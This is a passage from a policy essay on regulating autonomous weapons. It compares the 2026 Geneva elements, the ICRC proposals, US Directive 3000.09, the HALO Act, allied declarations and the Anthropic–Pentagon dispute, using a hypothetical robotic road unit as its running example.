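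The December draft would have required states to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. By the last week, the chair's suggested wording no longer limited the number of attacks, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore that limit.

A limit on the number of unsupervised attacks is worth having. In the earlier example, a 40-minute jam led the robots to make 400 unsupervised attacks, about 20 of them on the wrong target. A limit of one attack per robot while out of contact would have halved both figures. A limit of 20 attacks for the whole unit would have reduced the expected number of mistakes to one, but the robots would have to keep a shared count over the radio links that the enemy is jamming. The commander could solve this by assigning one attack each to 20 robots beforehand and having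 the other 180 hold their fire whenever they lose contact.

Canada did not regard these measures as existing or cumulative obligations, while Egypt and the ICRC insisted that they were not optional. Even the ICRC acknowledged that the measures set no maximum area or period, and that some required only that users be able to impose a limit. An army could therefore let the road unit operate across a whole province for a year and still claim to comply. The general ban on uncontrolled effects would be a better argument against such an operation than these measures.

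Paragraph 36(d) covers changes to the mission. The corresponding rule in the December draft was that a system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The road unit should meet this rule if people set its zone, thresholds and orders and the army freezes its software during missions. If the classifier kept learning on the road, it could start to classify a new group of people as fighters without changing any parameter a commander would recognise.

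A strict reading of the 2026 Geneva text would prohibit Arkin's ethical adaptor, one of the design's safety features. The adaptor takes weapons away from a robot after a bad strike, which changes the mission significantly without human approval. Negotiators could fix this by adding a short clause that allows the machine to tighten its limits but never to loosen them.

Türkiye read 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised. Autonomous navigation is mostly harmless, but a robot that may shoot to protect itself lacks one of the main advantages that Arkin claimed robots have over frightened soldiers.

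The December draft required timely deactivation "and/or" some automatic means of self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, but did not define "timely". The unit's stop button meets this requirement while the link works. When the link fails, a timer would meet it on paper, but how much harm the timer prevents depends heavily on its setting. In the 40-minute jam, robots set to shut down after 30 minutes without contact would already have made 300 attacks by then, compared with 20 if they were set to shut down after two minutes.

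### Testing and automation bias

The December draft required states to ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. In den Bosch later changed this to require only that these *can* be understood, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. His summary of the adopted text keeps the weaker version.

The change in wording matters when the engineers know that the software confuses tractors with tanks in heavy rain but the commander doesn't. An army could argue that the weapon was capable of being understood because the test report was on file. The earlier wording would have made it harder to excuse a commander who had never seen the report.

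The July draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL, so In den Bosch added an explanation of each to the September draft. The governor's decisions would be easy to trace, but the classifier's would be hard to explain. An investigator could trace the shot that killed the farmer back to a score of 0.97, but might not be able to explain why the classifier gave that score.

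Paragraph 37 still covers legal reviews, and Türkiye understands it as applying to each state according to its own obligations. The December draft called for a further review when a modification significantly affected targeting or the weapon's effects. The September draft used "material" throughout, the word in Buchan's test, and an army that retrains its classifier would still have to decide what "material" means.

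Under the December draft, states would take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias, people's excessive trust in machines, "as much as possible". Human Rights Watch and Armenia both welcomed provisions on bias in the later drafts, without distinguishing automation bias from bias in data. The road unit would probably fail any serious version of this requirement during heavy fighting, when each supervisor has 100 proposals an hour. Planting known errors among the proposals and hiring more supervisors would both be good ways to comply.

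The ethics code could make this problem worse. If the screen shows that an "ethical governor" has cleared a target, a tired supervisor may well check it less carefully than a target with no label. The army could reduce the risk by hiding the governor's verdict until the supervisor has made a first judgment, though this would use some of the 36 seconds.

### Who answers for the farmer

The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and required a responsible chain of human command. It also called for understandable screens, training, and effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations. The adopted text still has measures on responsibility and accountability, but In den Bosch said on 3 September that he had cut a later paragraph to its essentials to avoid "interfering in internal matters".

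These rules would stop the army from blaming the robot for the farmer's death, but his widow might still have no one to hold responsible. A state could comply with the accountability provisions by investigating thoroughly and concluding that nobody was at fault.

Arkin's responsibility advisor fits the idea of a responsible chain of command. But the person who accepts responsibility needs to know what the software is likely to do, and the weaker wording on understanding makes it easier for an army to choose someone who doesn't.

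### The ICRC's stricter rules

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation but proposed two additions in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the landmine treaties. The second addition would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars.

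These two rules would be much easier to apply to the road unit than anything in the adopted text:

| Target | Under the Geneva elements | Under the ICRC's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Permitted if the attack complies with IHL | Permitted on the same condition |
| Tank on the closed stretch | Permitted if the attack complies with IHL | Permitted on the same condition |
| Pickup truck carrying fighters | Permitted if the attack complies with IHL | Prohibited |
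| Bridge that enemy tanks will cross | Permitted if the attack complies with IHL | Prohibited |
| Fighter on foot | Permitted if the attack complies with IHL | Prohibited |

The prohibitions apply only to autonomous attacks. A supervisor could still choose the pickup truck and order a strike by remote control.

To explain the restriction on objects, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a few hours. The bus may be a lawful target while they are using it, but it could be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change in this way. The December draft used the looser phrase "military objects", so an army could have argued that the bus was a military object while the soldiers were on board.

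The ICRC's case against targeting people extends beyond the battlefield. Police could acquire the same machines, and a robot that can recognise and shoot a person on the road could do the same at a demonstration. Human rights law generally allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also obtain or modify these robots.

The ICRC's rules would allow a robot to kill four soldiers in a tank but not one soldier walking behind it, which seems strange. The justification is that the robot can identify a tank far more reliably, and that the soldier outside may be wounded or about to surrender. A military objection is harder to answer, because enemy infantry who knew the rule could leave their vehicles and walk past the robots, and the army would need soldiers or remote operators to stop them. In effect, the rules would permit a robotic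 anti-tank force but prohibit an autonomous robotic infantry. That seems reasonable while nobody has shown that robots can tell civilians from fighters, but it would rule out most of what supporters of the proposal want.

### What the text can make an army do

The text currently requires nothing of armies beyond existing law. Portugal reminded delegates on 3 September that they were neither negotiating a treaty nor developing new international law. France described the text as a collection of elements that could later form an instrument. The GGE recommended that the November conference endorse the elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument. The conference left the instrument's legal status undecided.

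Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements do not create new obligations or alter existing ones, and called the text a "technical reference". It also regards the definition in paragraph 25 as merely descriptive, and says the words "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard beyond international humanitarian law.

If an army sent the road unit out for a year with no limit on area, a critic could quote the Geneva text against it, but a court would have to look for a breach of IHL. The text's prohibitions would matter in court because they mostly restate existing law. Its more specific measures, such as limits on the number of attacks or steps to counter automation bias, would matter less. A lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a careful army does, and argue that an army that ignored them had failed to take feasible precautions. Russia told the preparatory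 meeting that human control is important, but that states should decide for themselves what form it takes.

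## National policies, voluntary declarations and company limits

States already have most of the freedom that Russia asked for. Apart from the law of war, the main limit on an army's autonomous weapons today is its own government's policy. Some governments have also made voluntary promises to one another, and some armies rent software from companies that attach conditions to it. For the villagers on the road, it matters a great deal who can enforce these rules and who can change them:

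| Kind of rule | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry policy | The ministry, through its own chain of command | The ministry or the head of government |
| National law | The legislature, through budgets and hearings, and sometimes the courts | The legislature |
| Voluntary declaration | Nobody, though other states can complain | Each state can ignore or leave it |
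| NATO principles | Each ally, for its own forces | All 32 allies together |
| Company limits | The company, through its contract and its control of the software | The company, or a customer with enough bargaining power |

### What the American directive requires

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012, and the current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

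The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop, although many people believe it does. Much of it is a procedure for approving such weapons. It requires only that a weapon's design leave people room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not require anyone to approve each attack or watch it happen. Small Wars Journal (2026) also overstates the directive, though less so, when it suggests that putting it into law would block the removal of people from the "kill chain".

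Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate". Officials who review a weapon look for human judgment in both its planning and its use. The commander's orders at six in the morning might therefore be enough, as they might under the Geneva text.

The directive's definitions are tighter than the Geneva ones in some respects. Both make an exception for weapons limited to a specific group of targets that people have already chosen, and the directive calls these weapons semi-autonomous. But the directive's wording excludes a whole type of target, such as a model of tank, from this exception, whereas in Geneva that limit appears only in the chair's explanation. The directive also covers non-lethal weapons, though not cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines.

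Designers must make sure a weapon finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions off, and testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, and gives no figure. At 60,000 decisions a month, one plausible reading of "acceptable" could allow dozens more villagers to be killed than another.

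### Senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs both reviews even if its operators normally choose the targets. So does a modified weapon if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

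Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that fire at objects to defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that fire at objects to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them

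The Phalanx fits the exemption for defending ships. The road unit should need both reviews, because it attacks people and its job is to hold ground. Its owners could still try to use the exemption for defending autonomous vehicles, which does not require a sudden or massed attack. They could argue that a pickup truck is an object and that robots guarding one another on a road are, in a sense, defending autonomous vehicles. The drafters probably did not have a truck carrying four men in mind, but the service that wants the weapon must also submit it for review, so it has the first chance to make this argument.

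The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Officials outside the service then don't check whether the weapon works. The duty to allow for human judgment still applies, as does the law of war, which the deputy secretary can't waive.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch called the revision an inadequate response to the risks. That criticism is fair if the aim is to stop these weapons, but the directive's reviews go beyond what most countries are known to have. Their main weakness is that the directive is an internal order, so the farmer's widow could not sue under it and the Pentagon can replace it without a vote in Congress.

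### The rewrite due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to apply.

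The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the military use of AI. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An army could meet that definition even if it corrected the classifier only after the farmer had been killed. The memorandum doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate human judgment, but it doesn't order the Pentagon to drop it.

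Experts disagree about how much the directive needs to change. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon system to cover the whole chain from sensor to shooter, which could bring much decision-support software under the directive. An article in Just Security argues for clearer definitions instead of an overhaul, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Yearly reviews would help the rules keep up with the technology, but officials could also use the reviews to loosen the rules.

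The Pentagon is building an organisation to use autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build up cheap uncrewed forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than those of the US. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

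### Senate bill S.4697

An act of Congress would be harder to loosen. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S.4697 on 8 June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would turn much of the directive into law and tighten several parts of it:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | S.4697 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels" of judgment | A designated commander has "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" |
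| Semi-autonomous weapons exempt from review | Those not intended to act autonomously | Those not capable of acting autonomously |
| Defensive weapons that cover populated areas | Usually exempt from senior review | Need senior review |
| Lost communications | No specific rule | No attacks on targets that an operator has not already selected |
| Urgent military need | The deputy secretary can waive reviews | No waiver |

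The change from "intended" to "capable" is an improvement, because an army can change how it intends to use a weapon faster than it can change what the weapon can do. The bill would also require records of the targeting data, the decision logic and the operators' actions, all of which an investigator would need to examine the farmer's death.

The bill's rule on lost communications addresses the 40-minute jam, in which the robots made 400 attacks that nobody reviewed. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version dropped it. The bill forbids attacks on "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not previously selected, which suggests that an operator may select a whole class beforehand. If the commander had selected trucks carrying fighters that morning, the rule would arguably allow the robots to keep shooting at trucks throughout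 the jam.

The bill would make a designated commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI contributed, so the army could no longer blame the software. However, it defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, who could be a general several levels above the command post. Such a general would answer for the supervisors' decisions without seeing the truck or hearing that they had 36 seconds each. The bill provides only that testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment.

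The bill's treatment of weapons already in use is confused. The Pentagon would have to stop using any system it could not certify, but also send Congress any justification for continuing to use it. However, one clever provision ties the Pentagon to its AI ethics principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so officials could not weaken the legal standard by rewriting them.

The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee. Two days after Schiff introduced his bill, the committee finished work on the annual defence bill, using a different text drawn mostly from a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to Liang, that text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would write the existing reviews into law. It also calls for human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and a central record of failures and near misses. It assigns the Pentagon's operational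 testing office to check that the weapons work. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

The less detailed House version told the Pentagon to update its own policy and left it more discretion. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the efforts in Congress but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, which was not yet law. S.4697 will lapse as a separate bill when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

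### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain's main public text is *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so the policy would not automatically rule out the road unit. In 2024 the ministry added a more detailed internal rulebook on dependable AI. Like its American counterpart, the ministry can enforce and revise its rules by itself.

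In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called on countries to keep weapons under human control and ensure people can suspend them at any time. Read literally, this is stricter than the American directive, because nobody can suspend a robot that has lost its communications link. But the paper is advice to all countries, and China has not published an equivalent of the American reviews, so outsiders can't tell what a Chinese commander has to do before using such a weapon.

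Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022. In papers for the Geneva talks, Russia has listed possible forms of human control, including limits on targets, area and time, and the ability to step in and switch a weapon off. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antenna, so nobody could have stepped in after launch. Russia could reply that it had limited the area, since operators had picked the petrol station, but a government's own list does not restrain it much if it can choose any item.

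Israel has no comparable public directive. It has said at the Geneva talks that human judgment will always be part of the process and that people apply it at different stages, from development to use. It makes a similar promise about its targeting in Gaza, saying that analysts check each target. But it has published no minimum for those checks, so nobody outside the army can say whether a 20-second look would break its rules.

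None of the four countries' texts mentions an ethics code in Arkin's sense. The American directive does not mention one either, although it includes the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which govern how people build and use it. An American weapon could satisfy all five without containing any code about hospitals. A weapon with an excellent ethical governor would still need the same reviews as any other.

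### Declarations, summits and NATO

The United States has also tried to spread its approach abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and Israel, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, states should review the legality of weapons, test them, train operators to avoid automation bias and keep the ability to switch systems off. The first version also included a call for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text, from November 2023, does not.

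These measures are sensible, and a state that followed them all would have a much safer road unit than one that followed none. But the declaration has no inspectors or penalties, and it does not prohibit any type of weapon. It is useful mostly because it lets friendly armies compare their procedures and put a little peer pressure on one another.

A separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in the Netherlands the same month:

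| Summit | States that endorsed the result | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | United States and China |

The United States and China both signed the voluntary text at the first summit, in The Hague. By 2026 neither would sign, although the text was still voluntary. Support fell by more than 40 per cent between the Seoul and A Coruña summits. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine did sign, so the summits still have the support of some countries with important armies. But the American and Chinese refusals weaken the argument that keeping a document voluntary keeps the great powers involved.

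NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Each ally applies them to its own forces, and NATO has no court to punish an ally that doesn't. The principles probably have most effect through joint planning and purchasing, because an ally will find it harder to fight alongside others that don't trust its robots. All 32 members must agree to change the principles, so they should be more stable than any one ally's policy.

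The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A manufacturer could therefore sell the road unit to a European army without meeting the Act's requirements. The exclusion would not apply if a police force bought the same robots. Extending the Act to armies would take new legislation, which governments would resist because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

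### Anthropic's refusal

Companies can set their own limits when an army depends on their software. The most important test so far is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial language model the US government authorised for classified networks.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's terms ruled out use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the company to remove both safeguards, and Anthropic refused. The company accepted partially autonomous weapons and did not object to fully autonomous ones in principle, but it argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them.

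In February and March, the government cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). A federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March, but the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label in the other case. The litigation was continuing in June. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude on the company's terms.

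The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the country fights. Few people would want a rifle maker to choose which battles an army may join, and a company's limits could reflect its commercial interests or its founders' politics. But Congress had not passed a law on autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" meant any use allowed by the law of war and the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's warning about reliability was also the kind a customer should want from an engineer, whoever makes the final decision.

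Other companies were more accommodating. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, its contract allows all lawful uses but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive does not clearly require human control of individual attacks, so this limit is weaker than it sounds. Google had already dropped its own limit. In 2018, after its staff protested over Project Maven, it promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the promise from its principles in February 2025 and did not need approval from any customer or court to do so.

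The June memorandum was partly a response to the dispute. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year for pressing needs. Freedberg reports that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model, and that the memorandum allows for such a waiver. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven, thought the memorandum came too late to affect the lawsuits but could give the government a "do-over" if it lost them.

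The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, block its use or materially change it without official approval. This makes sense because soldiers could die if a supplier switched off their software during a battle. But it also means that a company that wrote an ethical governor and sold it to the army could not keep one of the two keys, so it would have no way to stop the army from switching off the rule that protects civilians.
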